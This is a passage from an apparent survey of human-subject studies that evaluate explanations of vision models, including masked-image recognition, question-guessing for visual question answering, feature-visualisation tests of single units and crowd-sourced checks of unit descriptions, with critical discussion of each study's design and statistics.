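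Müller and colleagues expected the opposite, that parts chosen by people would be easier to classify. They used 60 photographs in three groups of 20: objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). They made four masked images from each photograph, each showing exactly 5% of its area. Two were based on data from an earlier group of 25 people, one on their eye movements and the other on outlines they had drawn around the most relevant area. The other two came from Grad-CAM and XRAI, attribution methods applied to a ResNet-152 network. XRAI divides the photograph into regions and scores each region as a whole.

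Participants saw a word such as "desert" for one second, then a masked image, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. This is easier than naming an object unaided, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each experiment had 24 participants, who judged all 240 masked images. In the first experiment, a wrong label could come from any other class, so people could reject "desert" for a dark square without knowing that it was a computer monitor. To prevent this, the second experiment paired each class only with the most similar one, such as lighthouse with windmill.

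The researchers also gave the same masked images to the network. They counted its answer as correct if the right class was among its top five choices out of 365.

| Photographs and source of the visible 5% | People, first experiment | People, second experiment | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, eye movements | 96.9% | 96.0% | 35% |
| Objects, drawn outlines | 95.8% | 95.8% | 80% |
| Objects, Grad-CAM | 88.1% | 85.0% | 30% |
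| Objects, XRAI | 90.8% | 92.5% | 50% |
| Indoor scenes, eye movements | 95.1% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Indoor scenes, drawn outlines | 95.1% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Indoor scenes, Grad-CAM | 94.6% | 94.0% | 0% |
| Indoor scenes, XRAI | 87.5% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Landscapes, eye movements | 90.0% | 87.1% | 5% |
| Landscapes, drawn outlines | 87.9% | 89.6% | 15% |
| Landscapes, Grad-CAM | 88.7% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Landscapes, XRAI | 82.1% | 80.6% | 0% |

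Over all photographs in the second experiment, people were right 92.3% of the time with parts from eye movements, 92.2% with drawn outlines, 88.0% with Grad-CAM and 85.6% with XRAI. The overall difference between Grad-CAM and XRAI, the two attribution methods, was not statistically significant, but Grad-CAM was clearly worse on objects and clearly better on indoor scenes. Testing only one kind of photograph would therefore have made one method appear better overall. Grad-CAM tended to show the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill, although the top distinguishes the two. In dining rooms it often picked the dishes on the table, while XRAI picked chair seats, table legs or windows, which could belong to almost any room.

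The 2019 and 2023 results are compatible, because different parts of an image help in each task. Seeing the wearer helps people come up with the word "kimono" unaided, while people mainly need to see the top of a building to tell a lighthouse from a windmill. Müller and colleagues suspect that asking people to select parts by hand, as in 2019, misses the context they use. Their data give little support to this, since the hand-drawn outlines worked about as well as the eye movements.

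People and the network differed most on those two human sources. People did equally well with both, but the network recognised 16 of 20 photographs of objects from the drawn outlines and only 7 from the eye movements. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the many small, sharp-edged blobs that eye movements produce, which people could easily ignore. The network also did better with the outlines than with either explanation of its own decisions, so a method that explains a network doesn't necessarily find the 5% of the image from which that network could best recognise the object.

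The researchers conclude from very few photographs that the results for people and the network largely agreed on the two attribution methods. The network recognised 10 objects with XRAI and 6 with Grad-CAM, but no landscapes with XRAI and 3 with Grad-CAM. It recognised no indoor scenes until the researchers enlarged the visible area. XRAI was the best source for the network when about 25% or more of the area was visible, although it had been the worst for people at 5%. The researchers did not show people the larger versions, so it is unknown whether people's ranking would also have changed.

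### Limiting time instead of area

Researchers can also make recognition difficult by showing a complete picture very briefly. The facial-expression study in *SketchXplain* showed 72 pictures to each of 176 people. The pictures were photographs, heatmaps, partly masked photographs and three kinds of line drawing. In the main study, each picture was on screen for between 33 and 167 milliseconds. Images of random lines appeared just before and after each picture.

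When people saw an image for 33 milliseconds, they matched the AI's label more often with the new sketches than with the original photographs. With more time, they did better with the photographs. They did worst with bare heatmaps at every viewing time, and extra time did not help.

This is good evidence that people read line drawings quickly, but weaker evidence that the sketches explain anything. A simple outline of the eyes, nose and mouth also beat the photograph at 33 milliseconds, and the program that draws it uses only the positions of facial features, not the AI's prediction. The procedure for making the new sketches also adjusts the lines to match the text of the label, such as "happy", so people may recognise the label because the program drew it into the picture.

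After each picture, participants also reported which facial movements they had seen, such as raised eyebrows, and here the new sketches had a clearer advantage. Whenever participants had more than 33 milliseconds to look, they recalled more of the relevant movements from these sketches than from any other kind of picture except the full photograph.

### Replacing the human guesser with a machine

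Human guessers are slow and can be expensive. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) estimates that one earlier study of images that excite parts of a network cost $12,000, and proposes using a model to make the judgements instead. The evidence on such substitutes is mixed for masked images.

The results of Lu and colleagues are fairly encouraging. On each set of photographs, the classifier ranked the five orders as people did, except that two adjacent orders were swapped. People's rankings for food and for animals differed from each other by just as much. However, the sizes of the gaps between the orders' scores did not match. On animals, people did nearly as well with Guided Backpropagation as with Grad-CAM, while the classifier scored only half as well. People can apparently recognise an animal from scattered edges that are of little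 use to a classifier.

The choice of machine test also affects how the methods rank. Lu and colleagues tried a reversed version that removes the most important pixels first and measures how fast the classifier fails. On food images, this test ranked Grad-CAM last, below the random baseline, although Grad-CAM was the best method for people.

Biessmann and Refiano found that their network's accuracy on the masked faces gave no clear ranking of the three methods, and concluded that machine scores do not represent what helps people. Their network was a poor choice for showing this because it could hardly tell the two expressions apart even on full photographs. By their own figures, it was right on about 59% of the 114 unmasked photographs, and always answering "happy" would have been right on 61%. Its accuracy on the masked faces therefore can't be expected to show which masks preserve the difference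 between the expressions.

It also matters whether people's or a network's recognition determined the images. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a 2016 experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or coarsened photographs in small steps until most people could no longer name the object. The last step lowered people's recognition rate by 71 percentage points, but that of computer-vision programs by only 14. When the crops were based on what a network could recognize, the network's performance dropped fairly sharply and people's only a little. Müller and colleagues similarly used the same network to make the decisions and to test the explanations of them. That is a sensible way to check whether the visible parts are enough for the network, but a substitute for people should be a separate model that makes the mistakes people make.

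Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are more natural candidates than these older classifiers, and researchers already use them as raters. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) altered the inner workings of an image generator and checked whether the pictures changed as intended, for example whether a cat had disappeared. People labelled the pictures from ten such experiments without knowing what the researchers had altered. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, whose pairwise agreement ranged from 0.71 to 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A vision-language model also labelled the pictures from all ten experiments and was the only rater for two further generators.

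Those pictures were complete, however, and a model that reliably detects a cat in a complete picture may still need to see more or less of the cat than a person does. Müller and colleagues have published their masked images and their participants' answers, so researchers could test a vision-language model for this difference. Even a highly accurate model would qualify only if it also had trouble where people did, with Grad-CAM's lighthouses and XRAI's dining rooms, because otherwise it would rank the methods differently.

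## Inferring the question put to the model

Visual question answering is a good setting for a guessing task because participants who can tell which question a model was answering probably learned it from the explanation image. A photograph of a lighthouse could prompt dozens of questions, and the photograph alone does not show which one was asked. If participants had to guess the label instead, they could often answer "lighthouse" without the explanation.

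### Building a trial

Photographs with several questions are easy to find. Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015), in *Visual7W*, collected 327,939 questions and answers about 47,300 photographs, or about seven for each. As an invented example, take a photograph of a woman with an umbrella who is walking a dog past a clock tower. A researcher puts four questions to the model:

- What colour is the umbrella?
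- Is the umbrella striped?
- What breed is the dog?
- What time does the clock show?

An attribution method computes a heatmap for each of four questions about a photograph. A participant sees the photograph, one of the heatmaps and the list of questions, and picks the question that the heatmap belongs to. The researcher has to hide the model's answer, since an answer such as "ten past four" would give the question away. Questions borrowed from other photographs would make poor distractors, because anyone can rule out a question about a horse if the photograph has no horse in it. Each option should also be the right one equally often, as in the study by Bilgiç and colleagues, so that people who ignore the heatmap score only 25%.

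The heatmaps can come from current models. *AnswerMap* (2026) describes a method that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no", so it doesn't require access to the model's internals. It cuts the photograph into horizontal and vertical strips, shows the model one strip at a time, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. The heat in the cell where row *i* crosses column *j* is the product of the two probabilities of "yes":

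$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \times p_j^{\text{col}}$$

An 8-by-8 map takes 16 such queries. To check the maps against the model, the researchers greyed out the hottest eighth of each photograph and asked the original question again. For questions about written text in photographs, this changed 53.4% of the correct answers, compared with 8.2% when they greyed out a random region of the same size. For a broader set of questions, the figures were 22.4% and 4.5%. The maps find regions that affect the model's answers, but most of the correct answers to the broader questions stayed the same without the region that a participant would be looking at.

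Questions about two places are a problem for this method. If a question concerns a dog at the top left and a clock at the bottom right, both rows and both columns get high probabilities, and multiplying them also highlights the other two corners.

### A heatmap shows where, not what

Suppose a participant reads every heatmap perfectly and always knows which object it marks. For the dog and the clock, that settles the question. For the umbrella, two questions remain, and the participant can only toss a coin. If all four questions are equally frequent, the expected score is

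$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 50\% = 75\%$$

No attribution method can beat this as long as its two umbrella maps look the same. In general, with equally frequent questions, the highest expected score is the number of different regions divided by the number of questions. For four questions it is 100% if each has its own region, 50% if they form two pairs, and 25%, the chance level, if all four are about the umbrella. If some questions come up more often, a perfect reader who knows the frequencies picks the most frequent question for each region:

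$$\text{highest expected score} = \sum_{\text{regions } r} \; \max_{q \text{ about } r} P(q)$$

With the colour question at 40% and the other three at 20% each, this gives 40% + 20% + 20% = 80%.

The choice of questions therefore determines the maximum possible score, so raw scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. A score of 70% on the umbrella photograph is 90% of the way from chance to the maximum, while 80% on four questions with separate regions is only 73% of the way. Shared regions also shrink the differences between methods. Replacing a useless map with a perfect one raises accuracy from 25% to 100% on the clock question, but only from 25% to 50% on an umbrella question.

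The two umbrella maps could look different. A model that checks for stripes might rely on the borders between colours, and a sharp enough map could show that. A researcher could test for this by asking only about a single object, so that any score reliably above chance would mean the maps show more than location. A score at chance would be harder to interpret, since the model may really use the same pixels for every question.

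Sometimes the important difference lies only in what a model does with a region. In *MultiViz*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) examined a question-answering model that was right on only 5.5% of the items where either the correct answer or the model's answer was "blue". Their visualisations often marked the right object, but the model still got the colour wrong, so heatmaps of the right objects would not have revealed the cause. They traced the errors to a bug in a popular version of the software that swapped the red and blue channels of the photographs.

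Other questions don't correspond to a clear region of the image. When Zhu and colleagues asked their 2015 model where the carrots were (the answer was "At the top"), its heatmap marked the corners and borders of the photograph. People's maps can be incomplete too. In one version of the experiment in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016), participants sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question. A participant asked how many players were visible might sharpen two, answer "2" and never find the third. Someone guessing the question from that map would have little reason to think it was about counting.

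This limit applies less to documents, because the marked region contains words. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, the model produces a heatmap of the evidence relevant to the question and then a box around the answer. In one example the box surrounds "Vanderbilt University", so a reader could reasonably guess that the question asked for the name of the university, though "Who sent this letter?" might also fit. However, participants in that study had to work out the answer rather than the question.

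### Working back from eye movements to a task

Apart from the hidden text prompts that Bilgiç and colleagues used, the nearest tests of this idea come from psychology. These involve inferring a person's task from records of where they looked. In 1967 Yarbus recorded one viewer's eye movements over one painting under seven tasks, an experiment that *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* revisits. The patterns differed visibly from task to task, which raised the possibility of inferring the task from the pattern.

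Bahle, Mills and Dodd (2017), in *Human classifier*, asked 110 students to infer from a viewer's eye movements which task the viewer had been doing. The three possible tasks were searching a scene for a small letter, memorising the scene and rating how pleasant it was, so chance accuracy was 33%. Students saw the eye movements as circles (larger for longer looks), arrows or a video, either over the scene or on a black background. Each student judged 180 displays, without training or feedback.

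The students were best at recognising the search task, which they identified 62% of the time from circles on a black background but only 45% of the time when the circles lay over the scene. Their best result for memorising was 41%, from videos over the scene. The letter could be anywhere, so the objects in the scene were irrelevant to the search and may have distracted the students from how the looks were spread. Removing the umbrella photograph would make the task nearly impossible, because heat on a black rectangle could mark an umbrella or a dog. A black version might still show whether some types of question, such as counting, produce a recognisable pattern.

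The 62% is the rate for only one task, and any students who answered "search" whenever they were unsure would have inflated it. All the displays for each task also came from a single viewer, so some of the differences may reflect three people's habits.

Bahle and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments, with opposite results. In 2011 Greene, Liu and Wolfe showed people 100 images of eye movements over photographs and had them choose among four tasks, and the guesses were no better than chance. Two of the tasks were judging the age and the wealth of the people in the photograph, which may have been hard to tell apart because both involve looking at the same people. In 2013 Zelinsky, Peng and Samaras found that people could tell whether a viewer was looking for a teddy bear or a butterfly. Their participants had been taught which eye movements to pay attention to, and the objects a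 viewer looked at could reveal the target.

### What people can guess beforehand

Results on Visual7W show how well people can answer questions about a photograph from prior knowledge alone. Each question has four possible answers. For questions with written answers, the wrong ones came from other workers, who knew the right answer but had not seen the photograph. Zhu and colleagues then had five Mechanical Turk workers answer each question without the photograph. The majority answer was right 35.3% of the time, about 10 points above chance. For "why" questions it was right 43.9% of the time, since common sense makes some reasons more likely than others. A different group of five who saw the photographs reached 96.6%.

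Practice could raise this baseline. A small neural network that was given only the questions scored 46.2%, well above the workers, because it had learned from the training data which answers were common. Participants who get feedback over many trials could learn some of the same patterns.

In a question-guessing study, the equivalent baseline is how accurately people guess when they see the photograph and the list of questions but no heatmap. With only one hidden question per photograph, this baseline could be well above the 25% expected by chance, because people ask about some things far more than others. If it were 35.3%, a method that led to 40% accuracy would have added less than 5 points, rather than the 15 points measured against chance.

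The wording of the options can also give answers away. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a test about inconsistencies in scientific papers, had people answer each item from the question and options alone, then again with the document. The researchers also tested AI models, one of which scored 53.7% without the document when the options were ordinary sentences and 25.3% when they were in a structured data format.

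### Studies that hide something else

Several studies of question-answering models show people the question and ask them to guess another fact, which is hidden. In the *MultiViz* study, 15 people guessed the model's answer. They were split into five groups of three, and each group saw a different amount of visualisation for 20 items.

| What people saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Which parts of the photograph and which words mattered | 55.0% |
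| The above, plus links between words and parts of the photograph | 65.0% |
| The above, plus what activated the model's main internal features | 61.7% |
| The above, plus other items that activate the same features | 71.7% |
| The above, plus the weight of each feature in the answer | 81.7% |

Each row represents 60 guesses by three people, so the last step, from 71.7% to 81.7%, is a difference of only six guesses. With groups this small, only the overall rise means much. Liang and colleagues repeated the full version with 100 items and got 80%. But no group guessed without visualisations, so the study doesn't show how much people could have worked out from the photograph and the question alone.

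Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, asked people to guess whether the model had answered correctly. People saw the photograph, the question, the correct answer and an explanation (a sentence and a heatmap), but not the model's answer. The model was right on half of the items, so chance was 50%. People guessed correctly 57.5% of the time without an explanation and 70.0% with one. On a second set of items, where the model had to name the activity in a photograph, their accuracy rose from 51.5% to 80.5% with an explanation.

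The heatmaps may have contributed little. Explanations from a version of the system without heatmaps gave 61.5% and 76.5%, and that version also wrote worse sentences, so even the remaining gap can't be attributed to seeing the heatmaps. The sentences probably helped by revealing the hidden answer. The system writes each sentence to justify its own prediction, and when it wrongly predicted "vacuuming", the explanation supported vacuuming. Anyone who sees such a sentence beside the correct answer can tell that the model was wrong without learning how it went wrong.

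In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), people predicted whether the model would be right, and saw the correct answer and the model's answer only after guessing. Ninety people in six groups of 15 completed 10,513 trials. The control group saw only the photograph and the question. In every second block of five trials, the other groups also saw explanations, such as heatmaps, outlined objects, sentences or a mixture of these.

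People with explanations did better than the control group when the model was wrong, a difference that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tries. When the model was right, there was no statistically significant difference. This is more encouraging than *HIVE*, where participants accepted most of the model's errors, but people would also catch more errors if they simply became more suspicious of the model. The statistical test also appears to treat all trials as independent, although each person contributed dozens or hundreds of them, so the true odds are less extreme. The control group had far more practice, which worked against the explanations. Sessions lasted up to an hour and explanations take time to read, so people in the control group averaged about 275 trials, while those who saw every kind of explanation averaged about 56.

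*Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses a game called ExAG, in which the player tries to identify a secret photograph among five similar ones, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. Before choosing, the player asks the model questions about the secret photograph and sees its answers. Sixty-nine Mechanical Turk workers played 1,469 games. Those who were given explanations saw them for all five photographs, in every second session of five games.

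| Explanation | Games won with it | Games won without it, same group |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Answers to related questions | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% |

Ray and colleagues report larger gains, of 5.5, 10.3 and 7.9 points, because they compare each group with the first session of all workers, including some who never saw an explanation. Even by that measure, heatmaps alone made no statistically significant difference. The related questions helped most, but they also gave players the model's answers to five more questions about each picture. This extra information about what the model detects may be the only reason they helped.

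In an earlier version with 20 pictures, about 60 players could buy explanations with points. They won 47% of the 157 games in which they bought any and 28% of the 49 in which they didn't. Experience could explain much of this difference, because players bought explanations more often as they played more. Based on the published percentages, about 40 of the 49 games without explanations fell in the first half of play.

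Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, tested whether people could detect a hidden defect. They gave question-answering models photographs in colour and in greyscale, and chose items that the models answered correctly only in colour. The 160 participants always saw the colour photograph, the question and the answer, and half of them also saw a written explanation. All participants then rated the system's abilities, including whether it identified colours correctly. The explanations did not help them notice the defect, although one explanation for a greyscale photograph mentioned green trees. Participants who saw explanations generally rated the system as more competent, however well it had performed.

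## Guessing which image excites a part of the network

In tasks about a single unit inside a network, participants see images that strongly excite the unit and predict its response to new photographs. Researchers can compute this response, so they know the right answer without assuming what the model should have looked at.

### Making an image that excites one unit

In most of these studies the unit is a channel, which produces one of the grids that Grad-CAM adds up, and its activation is the average over that grid. Feature visualisation is a procedure that synthesises an image for which this activation is as high as possible. A program starts from random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. If *A*<sub>*k*</sub>(*x*) is the grid that unit *k* produces for image *x*, the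 program looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \Big[\, \underset{\text{cells}}{\mathrm{mean}}\; A_k(x) \;-\; R(x) \Big]$$

where *R* stands for the restrictions that developers add to keep the result from looking like noise.

The developers hope the image will contain only what the unit responds to, whereas a photograph always contains other things. But the restrictions partly determine what the image looks like, so a picture could be clear partly because of the developers' taste.

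### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images help people predict a unit's response. The study used a popular version of feature visualisation from 2017 and an older image classifier, GoogLeNet. One side of the screen showed nine synthetic images that strongly excited a unit, and the other showed nine that pushed its activation as low as possible. Between them were two new photographs, one that produced a very high activation and one that produced a very low activation. Participants picked the photograph they thought excited the unit, so chance accuracy was 50%.

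The researchers repeated the task using photographs chosen for their extreme activations as the reference images, and again with no reference images. Ten people who knew this kind of network judged 45 units in each of the three conditions, for 450 answers per condition. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with no reference images. The last result shows that the two new photographs alone were not enough to reveal the answer.

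Borowski and colleagues included photographs as a simple alternative to synthetic images, since anyone can find them by sorting a collection by activation. People did worse with the synthetic images than with the photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered 3.7 seconds faster. If Borowski and colleagues had compared the synthetic images only with having no images, they would have reported a gain of about 30 points and probably called the method a success.

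A second experiment had 23 participants, 80 units and several ways of presenting the reference images. With a single exciting image, people scored 64% if it was synthetic and 73% if it was a photograph. With the full set of nine exciting images and nine opposites, they scored 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. The ten participants with expertise did no better than the 13 laypeople, which suggests that later studies could recruit crowd workers.

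Papers on feature visualisation tend to show hand-picked units, so Borowski and colleagues also checked whether those are unusually easy. Their first experiment used 45 units, nine chosen because they looked easy to interpret and 36 drawn at random. People did only slightly better on the hand-picked ones.

Some participants said they worked by elimination. If one of the two photographs resembled the images that left the unit inactive, they chose the other, which they could do without knowing what excited the unit. The researchers were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image". A correct choice is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

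Comparing synthetic images with photographs may also seem unfair, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on real photographs. That is a good answer if the aim is to predict the unit's response. But people could match photographs by general resemblance without finding the feature that excites the unit, which synthetic images are supposed to help them find.

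### Covering part of the photograph

The same group designed a second task to test this supposed strength. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations*, point out that photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always show dogs' faces as well, so they can't easily reveal which of the two a unit responds to. If a synthetic image can reveal this, people who have seen it should be able to predict how the unit's response will change when someone covers part of a photograph.

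The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about a sixth of the image. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants guessed which copy excited the unit more.

Four groups of 50 Mechanical Turk workers each saw a different kind of reference image, and a fifth group of 50 saw none. Every worker judged 18 units, one from each of two branches in nine layers, which gave 900 answers per group. Workers were right 67% of the time with synthetic images (the paper's summary gives 68%) and 60% of the time with no reference images. The other three groups, who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch, scored between 66% and 67%.

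The group without reference images scored well above 50% because the photographs themselves give clues to the answer. A unit often responds to the main object in a photograph, so the copy that leaves the object visible is often the right choice. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing this copy would score 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky. People shown synthetic images scored 17 points above chance, 7 points above people shown no images, and 4 points above either of these simple rules.

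Synthetic images did no better than photographs at what they were designed to do, but the task may have left little room for any method to do well. The blurred photographs came close to showing people which patch mattered, yet they helped no more than the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers. In many trials the two squares reduced the activation by similar amounts, and people tended to do worse on those. Since people scored only 67% even with a near-perfect hint, equal scores can't show that the methods are equally informative.

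Zimmermann and colleagues set their rules for excluding careless participants before collecting the data. Workers who saw reference images had to get a full block of practice trials right within five attempts. They also had to answer two of three obvious trials correctly, avoid always choosing the same side, and spend at least 20 seconds on the instructions and between 90 seconds and 15 minutes on the whole experiment. Without such rules, a score near chance could mean either that the images were useless or that participants weren't looking at them. Setting the rules beforehand also prevents researchers from excluding participants because their answers don't support the result.

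They also repeated the original two-photograph task online with 260 workers and nine of the original units. Accuracy was 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. Across three versions of the task, accuracy was therefore 82%, 72% and 65% with synthetic images from the same visualisation method, and 92%, 91% and 84% with photographs. Accuracy was consistently higher with photographs, but no single figure can represent how well people understand synthetic images.

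### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

All of these results came from one old network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the two-photograph task on nine networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million adjustable parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some had learned from about a million labelled photographs and others from 400 million images with captions. The researchers thought larger networks might be easier to understand, because they have room to give each feature its own unit.

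They chose each unit by drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it, because drawing from all units at once would favour the later layers, which have more units. They tested about 84 units per network, 767 in all. They set this number in advance, using a pilot study and a calculation of how many units they would need to detect a 10-point difference between networks. For each network and type of reference image, at least 63 workers judged 40 units each, so that 30 different people saw every unit.

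More than 1,900 people took part and gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. Most of the rest failed checks such as the obvious trials or the time limits, and some came from people who had taken part more than once. The scores therefore come from people who had learned the task and were paying attention, and a casual user would probably do worse.

With photographs as reference images, people scored about 80% on every network. Few of the differences between networks were statistically significant, and people scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs on all seven networks where the researchers tried both. The other two networks are vision transformers, a newer type, for which the researchers found no sound way to produce synthetic images. People did somewhat better with synthetic images from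 a network trained to withstand deliberately misleading inputs, but still not as well as with photographs.

This study had no group without reference images, so its results can only be compared with the 50% chance level. That comparison is probably adequate, because people without images scored close to 50% on the same task in 2020, though that result is only for GoogLeNet.

A more serious limit is that the test photographs were extreme. They came from roughly the 200 that excited the unit most, out of about a million, and their opposites came from the other end of the scale. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the task for two of the networks with photographs from the 99th percentile. These ranked around 10,000th out of a million, so they still excited the unit strongly.

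Accuracy with photographs as reference images fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the researchers did not test synthetic images. Units that were easy in the original task did not reliably stay easy. So the scores of 80% or 90% apply to the most extreme responses, and people may have little idea how the same unit responds to the photographs a network usually handles.

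The harder task might be unfair, because a unit could respond to one feature at its strongest activations and to another at weaker ones. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest ones. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because two features can produce overlapping ranges of activation. Even if units do behave this way, people who have seen only the extreme images still don't know what the unit responds to at weaker activations.

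### Visualisations that imitate photographs

Synthetic images have improved since then. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of real images, instead of maximizing activation. The real images are photographs from a class, or patches of photographs that strongly excite a unit. For units inside the network, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response, so that grass, for example, does not appear just because the animals in the photographs were standing on it.

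In the main user study, 58 people mostly rated how well images matched a word or a set of photographs, a task with no right answer. In one part, they described an image in their own words, and a language model measured how close their description was to the hidden class name. On a scale where identical meanings score 1, the median for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for its competitors.

A smaller study with 42 people followed the 2021 protocol, in which participants choose between covered photographs. It used 13 randomly selected units of a network called ResNet-50, including four that stood for whole classes.

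| Visualisation method | Correct, class units | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | cannot visualise them |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier (the 2017 method) | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The percentages for inner units are consistent with 126 answers per method, which would make VITAL's lead over MACO eight answers. Even with images from the 2017 method, participants answered at least 87% of trials correctly, compared with only 67% for the same kind of image in 2021. The new trials must have been much easier, or the participants much better at them. No group did the task without reference images, so the results don't show how much the images contributed.

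Görgün and colleagues also report no comparison with photographs, which outperformed the earlier visualisations. This comparison would be especially informative because VITAL builds its images from the statistics of photographs that people could look at instead. Without it, the study supports the claim that VITAL's images are clearer than other synthetic ones, but not that they are the best way to learn what a unit responds to.

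### Describing a unit in words

Other programs describe a unit in a word or phrase. Researchers usually check such descriptions by showing people the images that excite the unit most and asking whether the words fit. This check has the same weakness as the extreme test photographs. If a unit responds only to black dogs, for example, the description "animal" would fit all its top images, even though the unit doesn't respond to most animals.

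Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, check descriptions against the full range of activations instead. Workers see a description and 15 photographs, and select the photographs that it applies to. The score is the correlation between their selections and the unit's activations:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \bar{a})(c_i - \bar{c})}{\sigma_a\, \sigma_c}$$

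Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the unit's activation for photograph *i*, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't, bars mark averages, and sigmas are standard deviations. A perfect description scores 1 and an irrelevant one about 0. The description "animal" would score lower for every photograph of an animal that isn't a black dog.

Doing this for all 50,000 photographs in the collection would cost about $600 per description. It would also be inaccurate, because workers made mistakes on about 13% of photographs in a trial run. If only 50 photographs contain the object, a single worker with that error rate would correctly select about 43 of them and wrongly select about 6,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore had a separate AI model pick the photographs most likely to affect the score, and weighted the answers to correct for the uneven selection. They also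 combined the workers' answers with that model's own estimate of whether the description applied. These changes reduced the cost to 72 cents per description.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested five description methods on 100 random units in each of two networks, with 90 photographs per description and two workers per photograph. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. The other three, two of which use large language models, averaged about 0.12. The researchers suspect that those two produce overly specific descriptions because they look only at the images that excite a unit most. Workers' mistakes lower all the scores, but a short phrase still seems to capture very little of what a typical unit does.

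Linear Explanations' win is less certain than the averages suggest, because the version in the study learns its descriptions from the same AI model that selected the photographs and helped settle the workers' answers. When the researchers left that model's estimates out of the answers, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but by only 0.02 and 0.03, not much more than the margin of error.

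### Predicting how strongly a unit will respond

People can also predict a unit's activation directly, as in the September 2026 study *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The study used two units from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ordinary units often respond to several unrelated things, but developers hope each feature will stand for just one.

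The results cover 16 of the 21 people who started, and most of them described both units correctly. The correlation between their predictions for the patches of new images and the true activations averaged 0.51 for the branches unit and 0.63 for the water unit, but it varied widely between people. Describing a unit correctly was therefore not enough to predict its activations well.

A language model that saw only written captions of the patches did better, scoring 0.66 and 0.88. It tended to do well on the same images as people, with a correlation of 0.62 across 14 images, though the plausible range is 0.13 to 0.87. The unit did not respond at all to six other images. The language model recognised four of these, and seven of the 16 people recognised all or nearly all of them. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions of the units than the other nine had.

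The user study included no ordinary units for comparison, so it can't show whether sparse autoencoders make a network easier to understand. It also covered only two units, both of which stood for familiar things, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of others.

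## Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, the right answer is whatever the model outputs, including its mistakes, so recognising the object is not enough.

*Keeping Parts Honest* scored the same answers against both the true species and the model's output. In its four-option task on birds, people who saw the new method's explanations picked the true species in 43.4% of 99 trials and the model's prediction in 51.5%, a difference of eight answers. The two scores can differ only on photographs that the model misclassified, so on those photographs people chose the model's wrong answer more often than the true species.

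*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In counterfactual simulation, people see an input with the model's output and an explanation, then predict what the model will do after someone changes the input, for example by blurring part of a photograph.

An explanation can reveal the model's output. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes an imaginary bird detector whose map always highlights the upper half of a photograph when it detects a bird and the lower half when it doesn't. Anyone who noticed this could predict every output without learning how the detector finds birds. Some researchers therefore show maps with the practice photographs but not during the test. This makes the task harder, because people have to work out a rule from the examples and apply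 it without a map.

### Predicting with the map on screen

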